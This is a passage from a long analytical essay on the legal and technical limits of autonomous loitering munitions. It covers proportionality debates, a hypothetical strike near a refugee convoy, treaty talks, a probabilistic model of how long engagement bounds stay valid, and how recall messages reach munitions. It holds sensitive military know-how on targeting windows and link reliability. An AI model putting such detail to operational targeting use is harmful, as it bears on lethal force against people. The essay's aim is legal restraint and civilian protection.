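Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, begin by asking whether the commander's decision was reasonable. Both taught law at the United States Naval War College but wrote in a personal capacity. They were responding to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

They argue that programmers exercise human judgment when they set the thresholds at which a weapon must hold its fire, and that the commander exercises it when he sends the weapon into a particular battle. Critics, in their view, look for that judgment in the wrong place. The commander must first understand the thresholds and the weapon's range and blast. The weapon then takes measurements and compares them with the thresholds, and the people who set and accepted those thresholds remain responsible for them.

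Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a force could handle proportionality by allowing a weapon to accept a fixed level of expected civilian harm for each type of target. They think a level of one civilian for a tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the fighting were too light to justify even that, the commander should not launch a weapon with a fixed level. They also stress that proportionality depends on the harm reasonably expected before the attack. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and fifteen people die, the attack was proportionate as long as five would not have been excessive.

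They apply the same standard to the word "feasible". A commander must use any sensor that would help identify targets, and may have to send a reconnaissance drone ahead of the munitions. He need not do so if the risk to the drone outweighs the value of the extra information it could gather, or if other operations need the drone more.

On this reading, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, offer the same chance of success and pose no significant risk to its operator. A weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters may be used only where there are no civilians. It must therefore operate within geographical limits and, arguably, time limits, because few places are always free of civilians.

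The United States and the United Kingdom take a similar view of supervision, according to *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024). They hold that the law doesn't require constant human supervision as long as users can exercise judgment about the situation. The United States has also opposed a ban on using these weapons near civilians, arguing that an accurate autonomous weapon with a small warhead might endanger fewer people than the alternatives when a force is defending a populated area. This is a good argument for a system that shoots down an incoming rocket within seconds, but a weaker one for a munition that searches a district for six hours using photographs from the night before.

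There is also a fairness argument on this side. All commanders act on incomplete information, and a long delay between decision and impact isn't new. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile that has a range of up to 2,000 miles and can spend a significant time in flight. If the law doesn't condemn an officer whose missile hits just after a bus he couldn't have foreseen arrives, it shouldn't condemn him merely because the weapon was autonomous. The comparison is imperfect, because somebody chose the missile's target and so knew which place to watch.

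They called a ban premature because no such weapons had "left the drawing board", but the Harpy was already decades old and fits the definition they quote. Their legal test doesn't depend on that claim, though.

They concede that the longer the time since a human last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable his decision to use it generally becomes. They count from the last programming, but their example concerns the age of the information: a study of civilians' daily routines that has gone out of date by the time the weapon strikes. They add that commanders who expect jamming should treat launch as probably their last chance to exercise judgment.

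### The convoy at 07:30

Neither the ICRC nor Schmitt and Thurnher discuss a case quite like the armour mission, but their tests yield fairly clear answers.

On the ICRC's view, the attack began at 06:00. The commander knew that the box contained villages and that his photographs dated from the previous night. Ordinary morning traffic was foreseeable, and so was flight from a nearby town if there was fighting there, though he did not have to predict this particular convoy. Yet his bounds contained nothing about civilian vehicles on the road. He therefore probably broke the law when he activated the weapon, before the convoy entered the box, and that would be so even if all twelve munitions had hit tanks in empty fields.

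Schmitt and Thurnher would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. He would surely have noticed that pictures of empty roads at night are weak evidence of what the roads would be like in the morning. If a drone was free at 05:30, he would have sent it. This launch therefore probably fails their test too, although they would reach that conclusion by weighing the circumstances.

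The two views differ when the commander has a better excuse. Suppose enemy tanks were about to overrun a friendly position, no drone was free and nobody had reported fighting near the town. Schmitt and Thurnher could well find the launch reasonable and treat any deaths in the convoy as a tragedy of war. The ICRC's test also allows for military circumstances, but the commander would still have to explain why he let the munitions operate for six hours across the whole box when the threatened position was in one corner of it.

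What he must do next depends on when he hears about the convoy.

| When the commander learns of the convoy | On the ICRC's view | On Schmitt and Thurnher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Never | He answers for what he should have foreseen at activation, and for any feasible watch he failed to keep | He answers for whether the launch was reasonable on the information available |
| 07:40, link working | He must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend strikes that would now be unlawful | The same |
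| 08:10, link jammed | He can't cancel, but this may count against his choice of weapon | He can't cancel, and the issue is whether he should have allowed for jamming at launch |

At 07:40, then, there is no dispute. The convoy doesn't automatically make every strike in the box unlawful, and a tank ten kilometres from the road may still be a lawful target. The commander could bar strikes on the road and the land around it, or suspend all strikes until the civilians had left the box. If some of them were walking at five kilometres an hour, they would take about two hours to cross it.

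He can do this only if somebody is watching the road, and even then he has only twenty minutes before the jamming starts. In practice, whether the outcome is lawful depends mostly on the half hour between 07:30 and 08:00, when the munitions could still receive orders but nobody knew there was a reason to send any.

### What experts made of an anti-tank munition

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tested how far specialists agree on such cases. On 22 and 23 January 2024 it brought 22 experts to Stockholm, including military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, and others from universities, civil society and the ICRC. They spoke under a rule against attributing remarks to individuals. Bruun, who wrote up the results, split each scenario into two parts. Participants first considered whether the weapon's design and intended use were acceptable,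 and then which restrictions it would need on a particular mission.

One of the two invented weapons, the Alpha-100, closely resembles the munitions in the armour mission. It searches 20 square kilometres for up to two hours and recognises tanks and other armoured vehicles by shape, heat and height. Its armour-piercing warhead has a blast radius of three metres. In tests it identified targets with 85 per cent accuracy in open terrain and good weather, and 65 per cent in cluttered surroundings. It can't recognise people, and it has no training in what it must not hit. It is used mainly where communications fail and nobody can call it off.

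Most participants tolerated using the Alpha-100 against tanks in an area free of civilians, mainly because a tank's status would not change during the attack. The user could therefore decide further in advance. Some would still have limited it to large, stationary targets of significant military value. A few objected on ethical grounds to any autonomous attack on a vehicle with people inside.

Participants disagreed more as SIPRI made the conditions less certain. In one variation, an upgraded weapon with 95 per cent accuracy targets tanks between two villages and shuts itself down if it detects a civilian object within 20 metres of a target. Participants disagreed about whether anyone should use autonomous weapons where civilians might be present. In another variation, the weapon attacks pick-up trucks with gun turrets on a highway that civilians normally use. All participants wanted much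 stricter controls, and more than half thought that nobody should ever build or use an autonomous weapon for targets of this kind.

They also disagreed about whether a commander must be able to cancel an attack. Many thought control meant being able to stop an attack until the last minute, and some of these would accept a weapon without that ability only in very narrow cases, such as an attack on a large military installation with no civilians around. Others considered real-time supervision and the ability to intervene desirable but not legally required, and would expect them only where feasible. They were similarly divided over the second invented weapon, which hunts soldiers in trenches for up to 20 minutes. Half of them would have allowed it, arguing that existing practice doesn't require an attacker to keep checking for surrender up to the moment force is used. They also argued that the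 law tolerates some time lag, though nobody appears to have proposed a figure for it.

Participants agreed more on what a commander must know. They thought the commander should be reasonably certain that the environment won't change materially after activation. That requires up-to-date information about movements inside the target area and reliable knowledge of civilian movements in the surrounding area. In the armour mission, this would mean watching the town as well as the box, because the convoy set out from the town.

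The exercise offers limited support for the armour mission. Each munition in that mission has five times the Alpha-100's area and three times its flight time, and the ground includes villages. Bruun observed that most of the experts who tolerated the Alpha-100 became uneasy once a scenario contained more than one source of unpredictability, whether in the target, the surroundings or the system.

The findings are also rough. Most participants were lawyers who specialise in the law of war, so ethical objections got less attention than they might have elsewhere. Bruun usually writes "most", "many" or "some" instead of giving counts, and some results are hard to reconcile. Most participants tolerated a weapon with 85 per cent accuracy, yet many called that rate too low in any context. An accuracy rate also doesn't distinguish between a munition that misses a tank and one that attacks a tractor.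 Some participants said they would accept a 15 per cent failure rate if the munitions that failed simply hit the ground.

### The treaty talks

A treaty could settle some of this by fixing limits in advance. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. By 2023, according to Bruun, states agreed that complying with the law may require operational constraints, including limits on targets, duration and geographical scope. The word "may" lets each government decide when such constraints are needed. States disagreed more about deactivation. Some wanted strict limits on any weapon that its user couldn't stop, while others held that the law did not require constant supervision.

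The expert group later reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, before the convention's review conference in November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but left open whether that instrument would be binding. News reports on the conference don't give the draft's wording on duration, area or deactivation, so they don't show whether the group turned the cautious 2023 formula into a firm duty.

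Political support for negotiations is broad. In October 2026 the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The ICRC described this as a call by 163 states, according to Anews.

The Geneva conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This was weaker than the negotiations on a binding agreement that seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer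 robots' pact*. The same report lists the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate creates no new duties for commanders. Work on an instrument is due to run until 2028. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could then block a binding time limit or a duty to keep the weapon within reach.

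## How long can engagement bounds be trusted before they should expire?

No treaty specifies how long an autonomous weapon's bounds stay fit to use, so the commander has to estimate it. The ICRC notes that changes on the ground become more likely and larger as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the situation becomes more fluid, but it doesn't give a rate. A commander who assumes a rate can use simple arithmetic to calculate a validity window, the period after which the bounds lapse unless a human renews them. The result is only as good as the assumption, but it gives him a rough idea of how much he would gain from a better sensor, a smaller area or a fresh look at it.

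### A simple model

Call a change relevant if a commander who knew of it would rewrite the bounds. Suppose relevant changes happen at an average rate of r per square kilometre per hour, and that one change makes the next neither more nor less likely. Over an area of A square kilometres, the chance that none has happened after t hours is:

exp(−rAt)

Here exp is the exponential function, and t is the information age, not the time since launch.

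A commander can also run the formula backwards. If he will tolerate a risk e that something relevant has changed unseen, the bounds should lapse after this many hours:

−ln(1 − e) / (rA)

When the tolerated risk e is small, −ln(1 − e) is almost equal to e, so the window is roughly e divided by the number of changes expected per hour.

The box in the armour mission covers 100 square kilometres. If r is 0.002, one relevant change occurs in the box every five hours on average. That value of r is invented, but it does not seem extreme for an inhabited area in wartime. The photographs are eight hours old at launch, so the chance that nothing relevant has changed since they were taken is exp(−1.6), or 20 per cent, and by noon it falls to 6 per cent.

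Suppose a drone flies over the box just before launch and the staff confirm that the bounds are still sound. At a tolerated risk of 5 per cent, they can trust the bounds for 15 minutes, but the munitions carry fuel for six hours. If the staff shrink the box to 4 square kilometres, they can trust the bounds for 6.4 hours, which covers the whole flight.

| Area | Tolerated risk | Share of changes the munition detects | Validity window from a fresh check |
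|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 1% | None | 3 minutes |
| 100 km² | 5% | None | 15 minutes |
| 100 km² | 20% | None | 67 minutes |
| 100 km² | 5% | 80% | 77 minutes |
| 25 km² | 5% | None | 62 minutes |
| 4 km² | 5% | None | 6.4 hours |

A small box is not enough if the photographs are old. Counted from 22:00, even the 6.4-hour window ends at about 04:24, more than an hour and a half before launch, so the commander needs both the small box and a fresh look at the area. The small box also has a military disadvantage, because fewer tanks will pass through it. It works best where the terrain forces tanks through one place, such as a bridge or a gap in a ridge.

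Onboard sensors help because a change does no harm if the munition detects it and holds its fire. If sensors catch 80 per cent of relevant changes, only the remaining fifth count, and the window becomes five times longer. But 80 per cent is hard to reach, because a camera might recognise a bus but cannot detect a ceasefire or a fall in a target's military value. If such invisible changes make up a fifth of the total, the munition has to catch all the rest to reach 80 per cent. Identical munitions are also likely to make the same mistakes, so if one of the twelve misclassifies a tractor as a tank, the other eleven may do so too.

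Repeated checks can keep the bounds in force for longer. To hold the risk at 5 per cent over the full box for six hours, the commander would need about two dozen checks. At the assumed rate, he should still expect about one relevant change during the flight, but his staff would notice it within a quarter of an hour if they could read the new pictures at once.

### The whole box or one strike?

The 5 per cent is the risk that something relevant has changed somewhere in the box. The risk that a given strike is wrongful may be far lower. If only changes within the surrounding square kilometre matter to a strike, the model gives a risk of just under 3 per cent that such a change affects a strike made at noon on information fourteen hours old. If all twelve munitions strike at about that time in separate places, the chance that at least one strike is affected is about 29 per cent.

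The same assumed rate gives 3 per cent for a single strike and 94 per cent for the whole box, so a defender of the mission could quote the first figure and a critic the second. The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful suggests using the figure for the whole box. Someone who asks only whether the launch was reasonable might prefer the figure for a single strike.

The lower figure understates the risk. Tanks and buses use the same roads, so changes tend to happen where strikes do. A convoy can also move out of the square kilometre it entered, and a ceasefire applies everywhere at once. The figure for the whole box is too high, because it includes changes such as a family returning to a farmhouse ten kilometres from the nearest tank. The useful number lies between the two, and a commander would have to choose the relevant distance for each kind of change.

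### When the target itself moves

A target's position also goes out of date, often faster than anything else. A vehicle that can travel at 40 km/h could be 20 kilometres away in any direction after half an hour. That puts it within a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres, over twelve times the size of the box. The area grows with the square of the time, so after an hour it is about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads, rivers and front lines rule out much of the circle on land, but less of it can be ruled out at sea.

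A missile sent after a particular ship has to search for it, and the older the ship's last known position, the more other ships the search area may include. A munition that waits in a fixed area avoids this problem by attacking any suitable target that appears there.

The U.S. Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missile had a range of several hundred miles and steered by inertial navigation, then used a radar seeker to find its target near the end of the flight. At 800 km/h, it would take half an hour to reach a target 400 kilometres away. In that time, a ship making 30 knots could move 28 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere within about 2,400 square kilometres of sea. Any delay between the sighting and the launch would enlarge that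 area.

Merchant ships and neutral warships use the same water as enemy ships. *Tomahawk Part 2*, an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, describes a 1980s simulation of 139 Tomahawk missiles. Only 17 (12 per cent) hit the intended ship, against a Navy goal of 90 per cent. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, and eight hit neutral ships, about one in ten of all hits. These figures are second-hand and simulated, so they are a rough guide at best.

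According to the blog, it is respectable that half the missiles found an enemy ship of some kind. That is fair for a battle between two fleets in the open ocean, but it would hardly reassure a captain who had to fire across a shipping lane, and the results caused great dissatisfaction with the missile. One obvious remedy was a receiver that detected the intended target's characteristic radar signals. This added a condition for striking, much like the Harpy's, that depended on the target transmitting, as ships tend to do when they detect incoming missiles. Supporters also argued that the Soviet Navy would have had to fear attack from beyond the horizon, however well the missile aimed.

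The Navy withdrew the missile in 1994 and converted it for use against land targets, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. The risk to neutral ships may have contributed, but the Soviet Union's collapse three years earlier had already removed much of the reason for a missile of this kind.

Its successors address the problem in two ways. Army Recognition's *US Navy's USS Spruance Destroyer Fires New Maritime Strike Tomahawk Missile* (2026) reports that a new anti-ship version has a range of about 1,000 miles and a seeker built for moving ships. All Tomahawks of that generation also have a two-way data link, as TWZ's *Black Tomahawk Cruise Missile Seen for the First Time in Strikes* explains, so a crew can send new target positions in flight. This reduces the age of the missile's information. A different American missile, the LRASM, relies more on its own sensors. gCaptain's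 *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy* describes it as designed to sink one specific ship in a convoy or a busy shipping lane. In the model's terms, this design is meant to reduce the share of changes that go unnoticed.

### Where the model fails

The formula assumes a steady rate of change, which battlefields don't have. People leave for work at about the same time, a town empties within an hour of the first shells, and a ceasefire changes the whole situation in a minute.

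An average rate of change can hide short periods of much higher risk. Suppose the average in the example is still one change every five hours, but nine hours in ten are quiet, with one change every twenty hours, and the tenth is busy, with 1.55 changes an hour. The 5 per cent window is then about an hour in the quiet periods and two minutes in the busy one. A commander who used the average to set a 15-minute limit would be over-cautious most of the time, but in the busy hour would run a risk of about one in three while believing it was 5 per cent.

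Planners can sometimes predict when conditions will change quickly. If they know when the school day starts, they can give the munitions a shorter window between 07:00 and 09:00, or forbid strikes then. Evacuations are harder to predict, and the attack itself may cause one. If the first munition hits a tank at the edge of a village, the villagers may flee within minutes, so the assumption that one change doesn't make another more likely fails once the attack begins.

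A single rate also lumps together hospitals, which seldom move, and traffic, which changes by the minute. The formula adds the rates, so the fastest dominates, and a commander who updates the list of hospitals every hour gains almost nothing if nobody is monitoring traffic. It would make more sense to give each bound its own time window and let the munition strike only while all the windows are open.

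Armies could estimate r by photographing the same ground repeatedly and counting the changes that would have altered the bounds. Published figures of that kind are hard to find, and collecting them would be slow. Under a standard statistical rule, an observer who sees no events can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below three divided by the amount of observation. To show with that confidence that r is no higher than 0.002, a drone would have to watch the whole box for 15 hours without seeing a relevant change.

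Justifying six hours over the full box at 5 per cent risk would take nearly fifteen days of watching without a sighting. That will not happen in a district with villages. Even then, the result would apply only if the sixteenth day resembled the previous fifteen, which is doubtful when the commander is about to attack.

The 15-minute window depends on the assumed rate, r, so it may not be right for a real mission. If the true rate is ten times lower, the window is two and a half hours, and if it is ten times higher, the window is 90 seconds. A commander who wants to fly a munition for six hours on one set of bounds is implicitly claiming that r is very low, and others can ask him to justify that claim.

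### Ideas from computing

Computer engineers have faced a milder form of this problem for decades, because computers often act on copies of facts that may have changed elsewhere. They use a measure called age of information, the present time minus the time when the newest update received left its source. *Real-Time Status*, a 2012 paper by Kaul, Yates and Gruteser, helped found the field. *Age of Information*, a later survey by Yates, Sun and colleagues, covers systems in which sources send time-stamped updates to recipients who need them as promptly as limited resources allow.

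When a new photograph arrives, the information age of a munition's bounds falls to the age of that photograph rather than to zero. For example, a picture taken at 05:00 that reaches the staff at 05:40 brings the information age down to 40 minutes.

The 2012 paper also found that sending updates as fast as possible can leave the recipient with older information, because the updates queue behind one another. The same could happen at a headquarters if a drone takes pictures faster than analysts can look at them. If the analysts work through the pictures in order, each one they see is more out of date than the last.

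When to recheck an engagement bound depends on more than its age. Ferguson and Kleinrock (2023), in *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information*, balance the harm from decisions based on stale information against the cost of each update. In the simplest version of this problem, harm grows in proportion to age and every check costs the same. The best interval between checks then rises with the square root of the cost, so if a reconnaissance flight becomes four times as expensive, it should happen half as often. The case they solve has a fixed update cost and a well-understood value for fresh information. A commander has neither, because the cost of a drone flight depends on who else needs the drone, and few people would put a number on the lives that fresh information might save, such as those of refugees on a bus.

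A technique called a lease comes closer to a validity window. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed it in *Leases* for networks in which many computers keep local copies of files held on a central server. Checking with the server before every use would keep the copies correct but overload the server with messages. Instead, the server grants each computer a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time the computer may use its copy without checking, and the server allows no changes to the file without the leaseholder's approval. If the leaseholder has crashed or the network is down, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

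A lease guarantees that no computer acts on an outdated copy of a file, even if messages are lost, as long as the clocks are accurate. This works because the server can delay changes to the file until the lease expires. A validity window for a weapon gives only a probability that its engagement limits are still current, because a commander can't stop villagers from moving during the window.

He can hold back his own side, though, and the lease works as designed in that case. If the munitions' permission lapses every 30 minutes unless someone renews it, and a friendly company wants to enter the box, headquarters can stop renewing, wait 30 minutes and send the company in. It doesn't need to reach the munitions, so jamming makes no difference. A government that controls the start of a ceasefire could do the same by setting it half an hour after the last renewal. I think this is the best argument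 for a short window, and it doesn't require an estimate of r.

The alternative is to leave permission open-ended and send a message when something changes. Gray and Cheriton describe a file system called Andrew that worked this way. When the server couldn't reach a computer, it let the change go ahead, and that computer could carry on with an outdated copy. A check every ten minutes limited the damage. A munition with a jammed radio and no expiry time could also keep using outdated limits, but without a regular check to limit the damage.

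They warn that a lease loses part of its term before the holder can use it, because the message takes time to arrive and the two clocks may differ. That loss was tiny in their system, but a military staff needs minutes or hours to study pictures, agree on changes and transmit them. If that takes ten minutes, a 15-minute window leaves five minutes of use, and if it takes twenty, the window closes before the munition receives the update. A commander in that position needs a smaller engagement box or a weapon that an operator controls.

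A slow clock is also a risk because the leaseholder keeps using a lease after it has expired on the server, whereas a fast clock only wastes some messages. Designers of munitions should therefore ensure that any clock fault ends permission early.

One of their findings probably doesn't carry over to munitions. In their test system, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies correct by 90% compared with constant checking. Short leases did nearly as well as permanent ones because programs tend to read the same files several times in quick succession. A munition may circle for five hours and strike once, so most of its renewals would only allow it to keep waiting.

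### Expiry by clock, by event and by fuel

A commander can end a munition's permission to strike at a set time or when a specified event occurs, or let it last until the fuel runs out.

| Expiry by | Example in the armour mission | Needs a link? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Permission ends at 06:15 unless renewed | Only for renewal | Ignores anything that happens before the set time |
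| Event | Permission ends after four strikes, or when civilian vehicles appear | Yes, unless the munition can detect the event itself | The munition may miss the event |
| Fuel | The munitions come down at noon | No | Has nothing to do with conditions on the ground |

Fuel already limits how long every loitering munition can fly, and for a very short-lived weapon that limit may be enough. A Switchblade stays up for 12 to 15 minutes, which happens to match the 5 per cent window for the full box after a fresh check. For a weapon that flies for nine hours, fuel is a poor substitute for a deliberately chosen expiry time. Engineers choose the endurance to give the weapon reach, so an army that buys a longer-lived model also extends how long the weapon is permitted to attack, without anyone having considered whether the information will stay accurate that long.

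Events are the most precise limit when the munition can detect them, as a Harpy detects when a radar stops transmitting. A cap on the number of strikes would suit the tank column, which matters less once four tanks are burning, but each munition would need data on what the other eleven had hit. Launching four and waiting is a simpler way to get the same result. The most important events, such as an evacuation or a ceasefire, usually reach a munition only as a message, so limits tied to them won't expire if the link is lost.

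A time limit makes the best backstop because it ends permission without needing a sensor or a message. But it applies regardless of circumstances, so it can expire too late or stop lawful strikes. A 15-minute or one-hour limit set at 06:00 would have protected the convoy at 07:30, but a two-hour limit would not. If the enemy jams renewals, every munition loses its permission within one window, and the tanks get through. What a munition should do after its permission expires is a separate problem.

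The limits don't compete, so a commander can use all of them and let permission end at whichever comes earliest.

### Time limits in mine treaties

Mines are the only kind of autonomous weapon for which states have already written expiry times into law. The oldest rule, in the 1907 Hague convention on automatic submarine contact mines, sets a time limit by forbidding unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The convention ties its other limits to events, requiring anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed their mark.

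The one-hour limit runs from the loss of control, which would be hard to pinpoint for a loitering munition. In the armour mission, the commander might say he lost control when jamming began at 08:00, which would allow strikes until 09:00. A critic could reply that nobody controlled the choice of targets after activation at 06:00, so the hour ended at 07:00, before the convoy arrived. The torpedo rule is also stricter than current practice. A torpedo that misses must become harmless, but a Harpy that loses its target radar's signal can go back to circling.

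The convention had serious gaps. It applied only if every state in the war had joined it, and it let states that lacked suitable mines convert their stocks "as soon as possible". *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since and effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which ships can set off without touching them. The study concludes that the treaty still influenced customary law on sea mines.

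The figures for land mines date from 1996 and are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the same convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. They cover anti-personnel mines that forces deliver by aircraft, artillery or similar means:

- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- A backup must also disable them, for example when a battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

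Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless troops fence, mark and monitor the area. For mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, troops may do without the fence and markings for up to 72 hours if they stay close by and keep civilians out.

Thirty days is far longer than a 15-minute window, but a minefield covers much less ground. A one-square-kilometre field that stays live for 30 days covers 720 square-kilometre-hours, while the armour mission covers 600, from 100 square kilometres over six hours. By the model's measure, conditions have about as much opportunity to change during that six-hour flight as during 25 days of the minefield. A treaty that limited only the hours a moving weapon operates would ignore the area it covers, so a limit on area multiplied by time would be more suitable.

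The protocol relaxes its time limits on mines where troops can keep civilians out. That exception can't apply to a roaming munition, because no one can fence 100 square kilometres of countryside for a morning. The munition should be treated like the mines that don't qualify for the exception.

The protocol's attention to failure rates does apply here, because an expiry time helps only if the mechanism works. If each of the twelve munitions had a 10 per cent chance of its timer failing, and the faults were independent, the chance that at least one would keep searching for targets would be about 72 per cent. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing to stop, the combined chance would be about 1 per cent. The protocol gets from 10 per cent to one in 1,000 by requiring a separate backup, and a munition whose timer and backup depend on the same software would not really have a separate backup.

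States were slow to give up their old stocks. The protocol let them defer the 30-day and 120-day limits for up to nine years on mines they had already produced. A timer in software should be quicker to change, though an independent backup may need new hardware.

Many governments also came to think that time limits weren't enough. In 1997, a year after the protocol, they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC cites this change as a lesson for autonomous weapons that target people. The ban doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, which are a closer match for munitions that target tanks.

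The 1996 protocol sets no fixed number of days for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. It requires that, to the extent feasible, they stop working when they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were placed. The ICRC proposes nearly the same wording for autonomous weapons that nobody can deactivate in time. This principle is better than any fixed number because it ties the limit to the reason for the attack. But a munition can't detect that its purpose has gone, so somebody has to guess the hour in advance and set a timer. At 04:00 the staff had guessed noon, so the timer still had two hours to run when the assault on the town failed at 10:00.

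## How can the bounds be changed, or the weapon recalled, in flight?

When the assault on the town fails at 10:00, a commander with a working link doesn't have to wait two hours for the timer to run out. He can send the munitions new bounds or call them off. For either, people on the ground have to notice that the situation has changed and agree on a response, and the message then has to reach every munition. Armies publish little about how their munitions handle such messages, so the sequence below is inferred from what any dependable update would need, and its times are invented.

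### Twenty-seven minutes on the ground

Suppose that in the armour mission the pilot of another unit's small reconnaissance drone does spot the convoy's buses and tractors as they enter the box at 07:30.

| Time | Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 07:30 | The drone pilot sees the convoy | He doesn't know that munitions are searching the box |
| 07:40 | His report reaches the commander | It waits in a queue or gives the wrong place |
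| 07:45 | The commander decides to bar strikes near the road | He waits for a second report |
| 07:53 | His staff finish writing the new bound | A wrong digit puts the barred zone in the wrong place |
| 07:56 | A second officer checks it, and the ground station adds a security code | The officer rereads the digits without looking at a map |
| 07:57 | The crew broadcasts it for the first time | Some aircraft don't receive it |
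| Seconds later | Each aircraft checks the code, switches to the new version and acknowledges | It rejects a genuine message, or its reply gets lost |
| Last | The operator confirms that all twelve have switched | He takes silence for agreement |

People spend most of the 27 minutes before the first broadcast talking to one another. Refugees walking at five kilometres an hour cover more than two kilometres in that time, so a 500-metre circle around the place where the pilot saw them might protect an empty stretch of road. Barring attacks along the whole road through the box is safer, because it covers the convoy wherever it is on that road.

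The second officer should plot the zone and the sighting on the same map. At Kunduz, headquarters had both the gunship's target coordinates and the no-strike list, but nobody compared them.

The security code protects the munitions from forged orders. The ground station computes it from the message and a secret key. Each munition holds a matching key and ignores any message whose code is wrong. Without the code, an enemy with a transmitter could order all twelve to hold fire or move the box over another town. Each message also needs a version number and a time, because an enemy could record a real order and replay it later. If the crew loads the wrong key into a munition, it will reject every genuine update until its fuel runs out, but a test message before launch would catch the mistake.

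An aircraft should replace its bounds only after it has received and checked the whole message. If it applied only part of a message, it might combine a new area with an old list of protected places, and nobody would have approved that combination.

### Three broadcasts to twelve aircraft

From 07:57 the crew repeats the update every minute. Suppose each broadcast has a 60 per cent chance of reaching any given aircraft, and that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. An aircraft then misses n broadcasts in a row with probability 0.4ⁿ, and the chance that all twelve have the update is:

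(1 − 0.4ⁿ)¹²

| Broadcasts | Chance that all twelve have the update | Average number still on the old bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.05 |

The crew sends three broadcasts before jamming cuts the link at 08:00. On average, 0.8 aircraft still have the old bounds. There is a 37 per cent chance that exactly one aircraft has missed the update and an 18 per cent chance that two or more have.

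Three more broadcasts would have raised the chance of complete delivery from 45 to 95 per cent. The crew would have had to start three minutes earlier, at 07:54, and the staff might have saved that time almost anywhere in the previous 24 minutes. With only three broadcasts, the radio would have had to reach each aircraft 84 per cent of the time to achieve the same result.

Real failures tend to happen together, though. If whatever blocks a broadcast blocks it for every aircraft at once, the average number of aircraft on the old bounds is still 0.8, but there is now a 94 per cent chance that all twelve have the update and a 6 per cent chance that none does. Repeating the broadcast helps only against intermittent failures, and an aircraft circling behind a ridge may miss the sixth broadcast for the same reason that it missed the first.

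The operator knows less than these figures suggest, because replies get lost too. Suppose an aircraft answers every copy it receives, and each answer also has a 60 per cent chance of getting through. By 08:00 he would have heard from about nine of the twelve. On average, more than two of the three silent aircraft would have the new bounds, but he couldn't tell which. His chance of seeing all twelve confirmations would be about 3 per cent. More messages would improve the odds but never give both ends certainty, because the last message sent always goes unconfirmed. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

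### Hold fire first, amend later

A commander can narrow the bounds faster than he can widen them. The old bounds already allowed every strike that the narrower ones allow, so his staff have no new kind of strike to assess. A mistaken restriction may let a tank escape, and friendly troops may suffer as a result, but it is unlikely to kill anyone on the buses. Widening the bounds permits strikes that nobody has assessed, so it requires recent pictures, a legal check and a second signature.

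The quickest restriction is a hold-fire order that the staff wrote before launch. The crew could first send it at 07:46, a minute after the commander decides, and broadcast it 14 times in all before the jamming starts. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one aircraft misses all 14 broadcasts is about one in 30,000.

The staff then finish the barred zone and broadcast it from 07:57, with permission to resume hunting elsewhere. Each aircraft still has a 6 per cent chance of missing this second message, but one that misses it now circles without striking instead of hunting under the old bounds. The radio failure that endangered the convoy now leaves the commander with, on average, 0.8 fewer munitions.

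This arrangement has a drawback if the link fails early. If the jamming had begun at 07:50, all twelve munitions would have circled until noon while the tanks advanced on the town. An enemy who learned that a report of civilians stops the whole swarm from attacking would also have a reason to fake such reports.

Narrowing a bound can increase the risk to some people. If the staff remove the road from the permitted area, the munitions spend the rest of the flight searching the remaining ground, which includes the villages, and some strikes may move there. An order that shifts the area also permits attacks on new ground, so the staff should send it in two parts, closing the old ground at once and opening the new ground only after the full checks.

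Restrictions are also more reliable when messages arrive out of order. If a munition adds each new ban to its existing ones, it ends up with the same limits whichever arrived first. But a munition that receives "hold" and then "resume" will search for targets, while one that receives "resume" and then "hold" will circle, so it needs the version numbers to tell which command is newer.

### Relays and mixed versions

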